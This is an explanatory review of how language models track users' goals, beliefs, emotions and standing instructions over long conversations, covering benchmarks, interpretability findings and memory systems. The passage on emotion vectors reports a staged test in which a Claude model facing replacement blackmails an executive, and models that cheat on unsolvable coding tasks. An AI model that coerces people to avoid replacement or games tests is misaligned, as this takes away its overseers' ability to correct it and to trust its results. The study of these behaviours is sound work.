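# How well language models track goals, beliefs and emotions over long conversations

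## What it means to track the state of a conversation

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a given text. In a chatbot, the model reads the transcript of the conversation before every reply and continues it with the next message. The transcript contains what people wrote, but it mostly leaves out what they want by now, what they know, how they feel about each other and which of their earlier requests still hold. A useful reply can depend on all of these.

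The *conversation state* at a given *turn* (one message by one participant) consists of each person's goals, beliefs and feelings, and the instructions still in force. *State estimation* means working out the current state from the transcript, and *state use* means basing the next reply on that estimate. A *standing instruction* applies to all later replies until the user changes or withdraws it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, use a restaurant search to distinguish standing instructions from one-time requests. A request for a Spanish restaurant is over once the model has answered it. A request for only Spanish restaurants for the rest of the search stays in force, and the user can later update it by allowing French ones if no Spanish one is available.

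A model cannot observe the state of a conversation directly. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) treat the user's intent as a hidden variable that changes between turns. The messages reveal part of it, and the model has to choose its reply from the messages alone. Their hidden state consists mainly of a task, its details and a record of which details the user has disclosed. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a fuller state to generate training conversations. It includes unresolved goals and a history of trust, stores slow-changing matters such as the user's values separately from passing ones such as mood, and is updated every turn. They caution that these fields are simulator settings and do not measure a real person's mind. Researchers cannot observe a real person's true state, so they have to rely on what people report or what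 annotators infer.

### A group chat of 300 messages

Suppose four friends, Ilya, Maya, Tomas and Ruth, plan a weekend away in a group chat, where an AI assistant looks up houses and prices. At message 6, Ilya tells the assistant to quote all prices per person. At message 12, Maya asks for the cheapest cabin by the lake, and at message 14, Ilya writes that the rental agency refunds deposits. Tomas leaves the group by accident at message 88. At message 94, while he is away, Ilya reports that the agency has stopped giving refunds. Tomas rejoins at message 101, but the app does not show him what he missed. At message 120, Maya, who has broken her ankle, asks for a ground-floor flat near a station instead. At message 210, Ilya asks the assistant to quote prices as group totals from now on.

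The change in Ruth's attitude toward Ilya is harder to date. Early on she jokes with him. Around message 60 her answers to him get shorter. At message 97 she remarks that he has obviously decided already, and at 140 that nobody asked her, as usual. At 232 she mocks his spelling, at 262 she calls him a control freak, and at 298 she tells him to try saying that to her face on Saturday.

| A correct tracker holds | Turn 20 | Turn 150 | Turn 300 |
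|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's goal | Cheapest cabin by the lake | Ground-floor flat near a station; the cabin is a past wish | Same as at turn 150 |
| Tomas's belief about the deposit | The agency refunds it (true) | The agency refunds it (now false; the other three know better) | Still false |
| Ruth's attitude to Ilya | Friendly | Probably irritated with him; a bad week would also explain it | Openly hostile, rising since about message 60; the last message may be a threat |
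| Instruction to the assistant | Prices per person | Prices per person | Total for the group, since message 210 |

In message 300, Tomas asks whether he should pay the deposit tonight, since he thinks they can always cancel. To answer well, a model should tell him that the agency no longer gives refunds, confirm that he means the flat and not the cabin, and quote the price for the whole group. It should also avoid treating the last exchange between Ruth and Ilya as banter.

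Tomas's row requires *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others, including beliefs one knows to be false. From message 94 on, the tracker has to record both that the deposit is lost on cancellation and that Tomas thinks otherwise. Many *memory systems*, software that stores extracts or summaries of past conversation and supplies them to the model later, settle such conflicts by overwriting the older entry. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, point out that this rule fails in groups, where people hold different views at the same time. Overwriting works for Maya, whose new wish replaces her old one, but it would erase what Tomas believes. In their formal set-up, every message has an author, a time and a text, and the right answer to a question may depend on who asks it. If Maya asked about cancelling, she might need only a reminder, but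 Tomas would need to be told the news from message 94.

### Four abilities that can fail separately

*Retaining* means that messages 14 and 94 both remain available 200 messages later. *Updating* means treating the flat, not the cabin, as Maya's current wish. *Using* means that the flat and the group total appear in the reply. *Noticing a trend* differs from the other three because no single message contains the trend. Ruth's remark at message 140 matters only because she wrote differently at message 20.

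In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) give good evidence that the first three can occur separately. They studied eight open models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, on travel and service dialogues, and trained simple classifiers to identify values from the models' internal activity. After a user had changed a value, the classifiers could still recover the old value at its first mention in 87 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They recovered the new value about as accurately at its own mention. So the update had not erased the old value, and the model still had to select the one that now applied.

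They then sorted the constraints that models left out of their database queries. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters made 687 such omissions. In 230 of them, the model's internal activity gave no sign that the constraint was active. In 38, the model favoured a competing value. In 197, the constraint registered as active and the model favoured no competing value, but the query still omitted the constraint. The remaining 222, about a third, fitted no class clearly, and these models are far weaker than the best current ones. Even so, forgetting does not easily explain the 197 omissions in which the constraint registered as active. Zhu and Yuan report a related problem in free conversation, where models restate a rule correctly and then break it in the next reply.

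The evidence on trends is thinner and comes from short conversations. *Escalation* is a rise in hostility, distress or danger across turns, though each step may look minor. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), test personas talked to several GPT models over ten turns. When the persona was a lonely retiree becoming dependent on the AI, GPT-4o's score for detecting a crisis fell from 10.0 at the first turn to 4.0 at the eighth, a drop that an average over the conversation partly hides. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) used an automatic detector to look for risk factors in 705 conversations with 6,237 assistant replies, about nine each. A factor found in one reply recurred in the next more often than chance would predict. A single detection was weak evidence of harm, but repetition gave information that no single reply contained.

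All of this concerns the model's estimate of other people, which is separate from how steadily it keeps to its own goals and role. *Persona drift* is when a model gradually moves away from the role it was trained or told to play. The assistant in the example might describe Ruth's anger perfectly at message 300 but have started taking her side against Ilya. Or it might stay neutral and helpful but miss the quarrel. A test has to measure both tracking and persona drift to catch both failures.

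### Turns and tokens

Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the *context window* is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can read at once. If the friends' messages average 150 tokens, which is generous for a chat, the transcript comes to

300 × 150 = 45,000 tokens.

That is 4.5 per cent of a one-million-token window. When a model with such a window answers Tomas wrongly, message 94 is still in its context, so capacity alone does not explain failures at this length.

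A conversation can also have few turns but many tokens. Tack and colleagues ran programming tasks with seven user messages and allowed most models 100 tool calls after each. If a model used every call and each returned 1,000 tokens (an assumption, for scale), the total would be 7 × 100 × 1,000 = 700,000 tokens, more than fifteen times the group chat. Length in tokens lowers performance somewhat by itself. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages through conversation, contexts easily pass 100,000 tokens, and Claude 4 Sonnet did better when the testers cut its context to 10,000, but every multi-turn version still scored far below the single-turn baseline.

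Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PingEval*, separated the two quantities by experiment. Two copies of a model each held private information, such as a picture, and had to solve a puzzle by talking. Each player had 128 tokens in total, spread over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. In most games, results stayed flat or fell as turns were added, although more turns should never hurt, since players can always split a two-turn exchange into smaller pieces. On questions about pairs of images, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on dropped slightly, from 61.5 per cent at two turns to 58.8 at sixteen. In the picture-matching games every model got worse, mainly because the players stopped too early and left many of their tokens unused.

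Turns also matter because the state can change at each one. If a memory system revises its notes after every message, and each revision has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance of no errors is 82 per cent after 20 messages (0.99²⁰) and 5 per cent after 300 (0.99³⁰⁰). Real errors are not independent, and some are harmless. A model that rereads the whole transcript can also correct earlier mistakes, which a system that keeps only its notes often cannot do.

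### The older task: filling slots

Engineers worked on a narrower version of this problem long before today's chatbots. In *dialogue state tracking*, a system fills a fixed list of slots, such as city and date, from what the user has said so far. Williams, Henderson and colleagues (2014), in *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series*, describe a caller who wants a cheap restaurant in the north of town. The tracker records area = north and price range = cheap. When the caller then asks for similar places in the south, the tracker must change the area but keep the price range.

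These early systems worked from speech and often misheard it. In one example, the recogniser's best guess for "the north uh area" was North African food. Many trackers therefore kept a probability for each possible value. *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* (2025) gives the usual name for such a distribution, the *belief state*, meaning the system's beliefs about the user. A belief state suits the example of Ruth at turn 150, since her irritation is likely by then but far from certain.

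The caller's goal almost never changed in the first challenge, but it changed in about 40 per cent of dialogues in the second. The best trackers in the second challenge reached roughly 78 per cent accuracy, and speech errors limited the highest possible score to 85 per cent. Williams and colleagues left the user's attitude and expectations to future work.

Research then moved to written conversation, above all to *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of about 10,000 dialogues between people. *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that the dataset has 30 combinations of domain and slot, over 4,500 possible values, and an average of 13.68 turns per dialogue. The usual score counts a turn as correct only if every slot is right. *GEM* (2026), a system built for the task, reaches 65.19 per cent on a later version of the data.

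Open conversation has no predefined list of slots. No designer of a holiday assistant would have included one for Ruth's resentment of Ilya. Tracking beliefs also multiplies the entries, since each fact about the trip needs one for what each of the four friends believes and twelve more for what each friend thinks each of the others believes. Zhu and Yuan add that slot benchmarks score tracking on its own, using a transcript known to be correct, whereas an assistant has to both track the state and write a reply consistent with it.

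### How researchers build multi-turn tests

The simplest test replays the user's side of a recorded conversation. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) notes that this fails as soon as the model asks something the original system did not, because the next recorded message may be a "yes" or "that one" that answers a different question. Most testers therefore use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user.

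Simulated users are easier to deal with than real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. Among the human turns, 29 per cent were short and 15 per cent were polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per cent were short and 49 per cent were polite. People also used more accusatory language. The agent succeeded with 63.6 per cent of the people and with up to 77.8 per cent of the simulated customers. The choice of simulator also affects the success rate. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the user changed an agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points.

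A simulator may also react to the wrong things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared users' actual next messages in real chatbot conversations with simulated ones. Real users pushed back after 20.5 per cent of replies that challenged their position and 8.2 per cent of those that endorsed it. A simulator based on GPT-6 pushed back after 27.1 per cent of each kind. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Another GPT simulator and two Claude ones behaved more like real users, so the problem is not inherent to the method. It is still serious for a test of escalation, because a simulated Ruth who takes offence only at factual errors would never reach message 298.

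The second part is an *automatic verifier*, a program that compares the outcome with a known answer. Tack and colleagues start from a problem with a known solution, invent earlier messages in which the user wants something slightly different, and restore the original problem in the last message. The score is exact but covers only the last turn, so a model that misread the user for several turns and then recovered gets full marks. A verifier can also check the wrong thing. In the customer-service tasks it checked the final state of a database, and Zhou and colleagues found that people judged 70.6 per cent of the attempts it failed to be successes, and a third of those it passed to be failures or partial successes.

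Reference answers contain mistakes too. According to *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026), the first corrected edition of MultiWOZ changed state labels in more than 40 per cent of turns, and later editions corrected more. Measures that need no reference answer, such as the stability of a model's answers, are a poor substitute. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, fell from 61 per cent in the first five turns to 8 per cent in turns 81 to 100, while its stability score rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

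No program can check an estimate of Ruth's mood, so testers use a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's replies. The judge then has to estimate her mood too, like the model it grades. Judges do well when they are given narrow written criteria. The best one in *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and Zhu and Yuan's judge matched the majority of three people on 93.3 per cent of 120 replies. Judges do worse at rating broad impressions. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than humans did, on a scale with at most five steps. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) also reports that judges favour text they wrote themselves and that the order of the answers sways them in paired comparisons. Repeating the scoring doesn't show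 whether the scores are accurate. In one study the paper cites, two small judges gave nearly the same scores every time, but those scores correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

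## How a transformer represents goals and emotions across a conversation

Most current chatbots run on a *transformer*, a neural network that passes text through a fixed stack of layers. To answer message 300 in the friends' group chat, the assistant starts from a transcript of about 45,000 tokens. The network represents each token as a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and every layer updates that vector. Part of the update comes from *attention*, which adds information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the end of the transcript to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

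In attention, every token has a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds content. The current token also has a query, which the network compares with the keys of all earlier tokens. The better the match, the more of an earlier token's value flows to the current one. When the assistant answers Tomas about the deposit, a strong match with message 94 would bring the news about refunds into the reply, while a match with message 14 would bring in the outdated version.

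Chat software usually stores the keys and values so the network does not have to recompute them at each step. The stored entries are for tokens, so there is no separate record of what Maya wants or how Ruth feels unless someone writes one into the text or a memory system supplies it. Information also flows only forward, so nothing Maya writes at message 120 can alter the vectors at message 12, where she asks for a lakeside cabin. This fits Dokme and Heck's finding that after a user changes a value, the old one stays readable at its first mention. Whenever a reply depends on Maya's current goal, the model has to work it out again from messages 12 and 120.

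### How a model attaches a belief to a person

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how three open models answer questions about false or missing beliefs. Their stories are a few sentences long. Two characters in a restaurant each fill an opaque container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. If neither character can see the other, the correct answer to a question about the other's container is "unknown".

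The researchers ran a model on two related stories, copied its internal vectors at one layer from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as their hypothesis predicted. They repeated each experiment on 80 cases. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model they describe in most detail, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The model tags each character, container and drink by order of appearance, as first or second.
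2. At the word for the drink, it stores the tags of the character and container that belong with it.
3. When the question names a character and a container, their tags reach the last token. Attention matches them with the tags stored at the drink and retrieves the drink's own tag.
4. A second match uses that tag to fetch the word itself, such as "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each match a *lookback*. It resembles a pointer in a computer program, which holds the address of some data instead of the data. In one experiment that shows this, the right answer was "coffee" in the original story and "tea" in a second story. When they copied the last token's vector from the second story into the original between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was right in neither story. The copied vector carried the tag for the first drink, which was beer in the original story. Copying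 the vector after layer 56 produced "tea", because by then it held the word itself.

The model uses another lookback to track who can see whom. It gives a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" its own tag, and later tokens use that tag to bring information about Carla into the answer about Bob. The researchers used only two characters, so they could not establish exactly what information this step retrieves.

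If larger conversations work the same way, the model works out what Tomas believes about the deposit only when it needs to answer a question, by combining the news with who was there to read it, rather than retrieving a stored belief. This is harder in the group chat than in the restaurant example because no message states that Tomas cannot see message 94. The model must infer it from his leaving at message 88 and returning at 101. Nobody has shown that tags for "first" and "second" also work for four people and hundreds of facts. Prakash and colleagues also analysed only stories that the models answered correctly, so their account explains correct answers better than errors. They did find the same mechanism in BigToM, a separate collection of stories.

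### Emotion vectors and how they were found

For emotions, the most detailed evidence comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study by Anthropic of its own Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each one the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories, in which a character feels the emotion but the text never names it. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over each story from the 50th token on. The vector for an emotion *e* is then

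v(e) = average activity in stories about *e* − average activity across all emotions.

They also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues, to filter out features such as style and topic. They measured an emotion at a given token by how closely the model's activity there aligned with v(e).

The readings follow meaning and not just emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reports that some Tylenol has taken all the pain away and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" reading rose in the later layers, even though the user still felt great. The vector was responding to the danger of the situation, so these readings don't simply measure the user's mood.

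Adding a vector to the model's activity, a method called steering, also changes what the model does. In a staged test, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Steering it slightly toward "desperate" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and steering it by the same amount toward "calm" lowered the rate to zero. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat far more often, sometimes without any emotion showing in its writing. The vectors therefore affect how the model behaves as well as how it reads others. They are distinct from the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activity that reflects how closely it keeps to its trained role.

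### Whose emotion, and for how long

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the readings of emotion vectors at the end of the user's message with those at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. They used eight single messages in which the user's feeling differed from the one a good reply would express. The readings at the two places were barely correlated (0.11). Those at the marker had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotional tone of the coming reply, compared with 0.59 for those at the end of the user's message. So the same vectors mostly represent the user's emotion while the model processes the user's message, and the assistant's once its reply is about to begin.

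An earlier emotion can affect how the model represents later text. In another pair of prompts, a user says that a ten-year marriage has lately been either hard or good, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The early layers represented the party sentence almost identically in both versions. The later layers kept a difference, which peaked early in that sentence and was still pronounced at the start of the reply. The researchers also tested sentences about two people with different emotions. When the text mentioned one of them again, even by a pronoun, the representation of that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other's stayed low. This looks much like the lookbacks for beliefs.

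To find out whose emotions the model represents, the study used dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions were assigned independently. It found one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. The two sets were almost unrelated in direction. Neither was specific to the user or the assistant, and both appeared again when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore represents the user's emotion with the "speaker" vectors during the user's turn and with the "other party" vectors during the reply. In the friends' chat, Ilya, Maya and Tomas are all "other parties" while Ruth writes, and the study did not test how the model would keep three of them apart.

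The researchers then searched directly for a lasting signal of a character's emotion, present at every token even while the character talks about something else. They generated dialogues in which a character openly showed an emotion, hid it, discussed a neutral topic, wrote a story or talked about other people. A classifier trained on the model's activity chose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time. The classifier was right 39 per cent of the time on neutral topics and between 71 and 83 per cent in the other four conditions.

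When Sofroniew and colleagues ran the classifier over ordinary documents, its readings were very weak, and the passages with the highest readings contained little discernible emotion. Its apparent success probably came from learning quirks of the generated dialogues. They conclude that if a lasting emotional state exists, the model either encodes it in a form that linear methods like this one miss or leaves it implicit in the stored keys and values, where attention can recall it.

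This search failed in one model, on mostly short and artificial texts, so it does not prove that no lasting state exists. Given the result, though, the model at message 300 probably has no running measure of Ruth's anger that has risen since message 60. It can reconstruct the change if attention returns to the early jokes and the later insults while it prepares the reply, but a question about what to do with the deposit does little to direct attention there. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using emotion vectors as live monitors. To show a trend, such a monitor would have to collect the readings over many turns itself.

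### When each change depends on the last

Attention can find Maya's latest wish in one message, but some states don't appear in any message. For example, suppose a fifth guest, Omar, joins the trip, and the five keep trading rooms.

| Message | Ilya | Maya | Tomas | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ilya and Ruth swap | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Ruth and Maya swap | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
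| Maya and Omar swap | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ilya and Maya swap | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Maya ends up in room 4, although no message puts her there. Without the first swap, she would end up in room 1, even though that swap did not involve her. A reader who skips one message about other people can therefore get her room wrong.

Given four swaps, a network can merge the first two into one rearrangement and the last two into another, then combine the results, instead of applying the swaps one at a time. If each layer doubles the number of swaps covered, L layers cover 2^L swaps: two layers are enough for four, and ten for 1,024. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found evidence of this tree-like method in small models they had trained on sequences of 100 rearrangements, and no sign that the models went through the sequence step by step. Some models first worked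 out whether the number of swaps so far was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. These models tended to do worse on longer sequences. Models with and without this shortcut were accurate up to about the length they had trained on and then failed abruptly.

The number of layers needed grows slowly, but a model has a fixed number of layers. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes the resulting limit in terms of circuits. Earlier proofs had shown that a fixed-depth transformer, with the usual limits on numerical precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth circuits with gates that check whether at least *k* of their inputs are on. Tracking arbitrary swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. If the two classes differ, no such transformer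 can track the swaps correctly at every length. The paper extends this limit to state-space models such as Mamba, a rival design that people had expected to do better.

The proof assumes that the classes differ. Almost all specialists believe they do, but *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) still called this a conjecture in November 2026. The proof also requires at least five guests, because with four or fewer the tracking problem falls within TC⁰.

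The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it cannot explain why a model fails on a particular transcript. Ten doublings would cover 1,000 swaps, and large models have dozens of layers. Lee found that Qwen3.8-27B, answering without visible reasoning, solved only 3 of 100 problems that contained just two rearrangements. A lack of depth is very unlikely to have caused failures on problems that short. The model typically repeated the latest rearrangement as if it were the resulting state.

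### Why writing the steps down helps

A model that writes out the rows of the table can read each intermediate state when it writes the next row, so the whole chain no longer has to fit into one pass through the layers. Lee cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that, under standard assumptions, a transformer can track any system with finitely many states if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input. In Lee's experiment, the Qwen model's score on two rearrangements rose from 3 to 96 out of 100 when it wrote out its steps.

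Lee then tested ten models on documents in which five people swapped rooms up to 1,000 times, with five documents at each length. At 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got every room right in all five documents. GPT-6.2 Sol and a Gemini 4 model each did so in four, Grok 4.7 in one, and the other four models in none. Sonnet's reasoning took a median of 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps and 27,661 for 1,000, or roughly 28 to 31 tokens per swap. Five documents are a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between five correct and none.

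Conversations rarely consist of swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) helps show how much this matters by separating four kinds of update and testing them in sequences of up to 64,000. The group chat examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of update | Example in a group chat | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
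|---|---|---|
| A value that never changes | Tomas does not eat meat | Strong |
| A new value replaces the old one | Quote group totals from now on | Strong |
| A change relative to the old value | Add 50 euros to the budget | Falls to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Two values trade places | Ilya and Maya swap rooms | Falls to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

Most of the state in the friends' chat belongs in the first two rows. Maya's new goal replaces her old one, and so does Ilya's pricing instruction. Tomas's absence can work the same way, as a value that changes to "away" at message 88 and back at 101. At 45,000 tokens, the chat is within the range where the models failed on the harder updates, but the benchmark's inputs are full of updates, while a chat that long might contain only a handful of room swaps. Wording also affected the smaller open models in the study, which handled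 the same sequence much better in some formats than in others. An abstract limit would not predict that difference. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* does not establish how often the harder kinds occur in natural text.

Checking whether Ruth has made at least five hostile remarks requires counting, which the gates in a TC⁰ circuit can do. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model would miss a slow escalation. If a model does miss one, it is more likely because it doesn't recognise the remark at message 140 as hostile, or because nothing prompts it to count.

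Other architectures can in principle avoid the limit on swaps. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presented rearrangements as lines of code that sometimes print the current values. Certain recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from token to token, learned to track the rearrangements, while transformers failed. But a model with this capacity does not always learn to use it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also tested a 7-billion-parameter language model that combines attention with such a recurrent component, and after ordinary training on text, it performed at chance on swaps at every length.

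### When a summary replaces the transcript

At 150 tokens per message, a window of one million tokens holds about 6,700 messages. The friends will not fill it, but a companion app might after some months, and an agent whose tools return long outputs might too. The software can then replace the oldest messages with a summary.

Removing messages also removes their keys and values, so the model can access their content only through the summary. For emotions, the loss may be severe. If Sofroniew and colleagues are right that a model recovers a person's feelings by looking back at earlier tokens, then nothing else in the network preserves how Ruth wrote at message 20. A summary might describe Ruth as irritated with Ilya but omit the change from jokes to short answers to insults, which the model would need to check whether that description was right.

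Whoever writes a summary also has to guess which details later questions will require, whereas a model with the full transcript can select them after the question is asked. Suppose the assistant writes in a summary after message 150 that the group wants a ground-floor flat near a station, the agency no longer refunds deposits, and prices should be per person. All of this is correct at that point, but a model that reads only this summary at message 300 cannot determine that Tomas missed the news about refunds, because the summary doesn't record who knows each fact.

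Mistakes in a record can also last. This happened with Lee's method, although it replaces the document with a precise record rather than prose. A language model reads each change, and an ordinary program keeps the current arrangement and applies the changes to it. In one run of 43,687 changes, the model misread number 278, and the program's record was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end. In an early trial, skipping doubtful changes cut the share of correct final states from 80.2 per cent to 1.5 per cent or less.

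Swaps are the worst case in this respect because no later message corrects the error. People seldom mention what they have not heard, so a wrong note about what Tomas knows could last much longer than one about Maya's goal, which would last only until she next says what she wants.

One remedy is to carry forward a set of candidate states when a reading is uncertain, as Lee's program could do. In a replay of 24 misreadings, the true state stayed in the set every time, and the program never presented a wrong state as certain. In long runs, however, it could give no single certain answer at 74 to 99.7 per cent of positions. A summary of the group chat could similarly list both possibilities, that Ruth is angry with Ilya or that she is having a bad week, with the messages that support each.

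A separate record also has advantages. When Lee's program kept the record, all seven models that Lee tested at every length solved all the room-swap documents, including models that had solved none of the longest ones by reasoning. For Sonnet 5.5, the median time on 1,000 swaps fell from 136 seconds to 10. But those documents consist of numbered lines in a fixed format, and a simple text-matching script that used the same program to keep the record solved them too. When Lee tried 500 free-form comments from software issue trackers, a small model trained for the task identified the recorded value in 68.8 per cent of cases, compared with 61.0 per cent for a baseline that used only how often each value occurs. Messages between friends are more like those comments than like numbered swaps, so a running record of a conversation is most likely to go wrong when a model interprets what somebody wrote.

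## Finding and combining what was said earlier

A model that rereads the whole transcript avoids the errors that build up in a running record, but it still has to find the right messages. Researchers test this by giving a model a long text, adding a question at the end and scoring the answer. In the simplest tests, they hide one unrelated sentence in the text and ask the model for it. In the friends' group chat, this would be like asking what Ilya wrote about refunds in message 14.

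A sentence is easy to find when nothing else resembles it, but conversations contain many near copies. Suppose the assistant has quoted a price for the same flat on four different days, and Maya asks for the second quote. The other three match her question almost as well as the right one, so attention has little basis for distinguishing them. Researchers call this *interference*. OpenAI's MRCR test (2025) deliberately creates it by having the user ask for several pieces of writing of the same kind on the same subject over a long conversation. At the end, the model has to reproduce a particular one, such as the second.

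Two benchmarks from 2024 test memory across many chat sessions. LoCoMo, by Maharana and colleagues, has 50 conversations of about 9,000 tokens, each spread over as many as 35 sessions. LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues, has 500 questions about chat histories of roughly 115,000 or a million tokens. A LoCoMo conversation fills less than 1 per cent of a million-token window, so it hardly tests how well a current model handles length. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond a Million Tokens* that most such benchmarks reach their length by joining short, separate sessions, so the topic changes abruptly at each join and it is easier to tell where a fact belongs. LoCoMo and LongMemEval also cover only personal life, and neither tests contradictions, the order of events or lasting instructions. Tavakoli and colleagues had an interest in finding these gaps because they were introducing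 a rival benchmark, BEAM, to fill them.

### How BEAM works

BEAM has 100 conversations between a simulated user and an AI assistant, with 20 questions about each. Tavakoli and colleagues generated them in four steps:

1. People choose a domain, such as coding, cooking or therapy. A model then writes a plan with a user profile, a circle of relatives and friends, and a series of dated stages. GPT-4.1 adds material to each stage so that the conversation will contain contradictions, changed facts and lasting instructions.
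2. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, turns the plan into the user's questions.
3. One model plays the assistant and another plays the user. If the assistant asks something back, the user answers, and if an answer is unclear, the user follows up. Each kind of detour stops after two rounds.
4. GPT-4.1-mini drafts questions from the plan and the matching messages. A person picks the valid ones, and annotators split each ideal answer into small requirements. A judge model later gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each requirement.

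The longest conversations use ten linked plans that cover successive stages for one user, such as preparing for a trip and looking for a job after it.

The researchers compared three ways of answering. The model could read the whole transcript, read only the five exchanges that a search found most similar to the question, or use LIGHT, a memory system that they designed. These are the scores averaged over the four models they tested, with 1 as the maximum:

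| Conversation length in tokens | Average number of turns | Whole transcript | Search only | LIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 | 288 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 500,000 | 1,088 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 2,134 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 10 million | 20,870 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The shortest conversations have about as many turns as the friends' chat, though each message is roughly three times as long. All scores are low even in these conversations, so length cannot be the main difficulty. The four models (Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano) are also far weaker than the best current ones.

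Between 100,000 and a million tokens, the effect of length is modest and uneven. With the whole transcript, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 0.24 to 0.19, but Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 0.24 to 0.26. Scores dropped sharply at 10 million tokens because the transcript exceeded every model's context window. Each model received only the most recent part that fitted, so it lacked what the user had said earlier.

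### Ten abilities, and what each one asks

The items below are shortened versions of Tavakoli and colleagues' examples, which come from conversations about property investment. The scores are again averages over the four models at a million tokens.

| Ability | Question, with the right answer | Whole transcript | LIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | What amount did I say I had set aside as initial capital? ($50,000) | 0.29 | 0.40 |
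| Using the latest version | How much initial capital have I allocated? ($60,000) | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Combining facts | How many banks did I consider for a mortgage? (Two, named at different points) | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Ordering events | In what order did my concerns develop? (A list of ten) | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Working out times | How many days lay between my first and last viewings? (Two) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
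| Noticing a contradiction | Have I ever attended a property webinar? (You have said both; which is correct?) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Summarising | How did my plans for rental property develop? | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Following an instruction | How should I allocate my funds? (With itemised costs, as the user always wants) | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Following a preference | How should I compare properties? (Step by step and with data, as the user prefers) | 0.43 | 0.55 |
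| Declining to answer | What did Manuel advise about management companies? (The user never said) | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The first two questions appear to concern the same user and are almost identical. The expected answer is the old figure for "did I say" and the new one for "have I allocated". A model that answered $60,000 both times would lose marks on the first question, although many people would accept that answer. Low scores on questions like these may partly reflect ambiguous wording.

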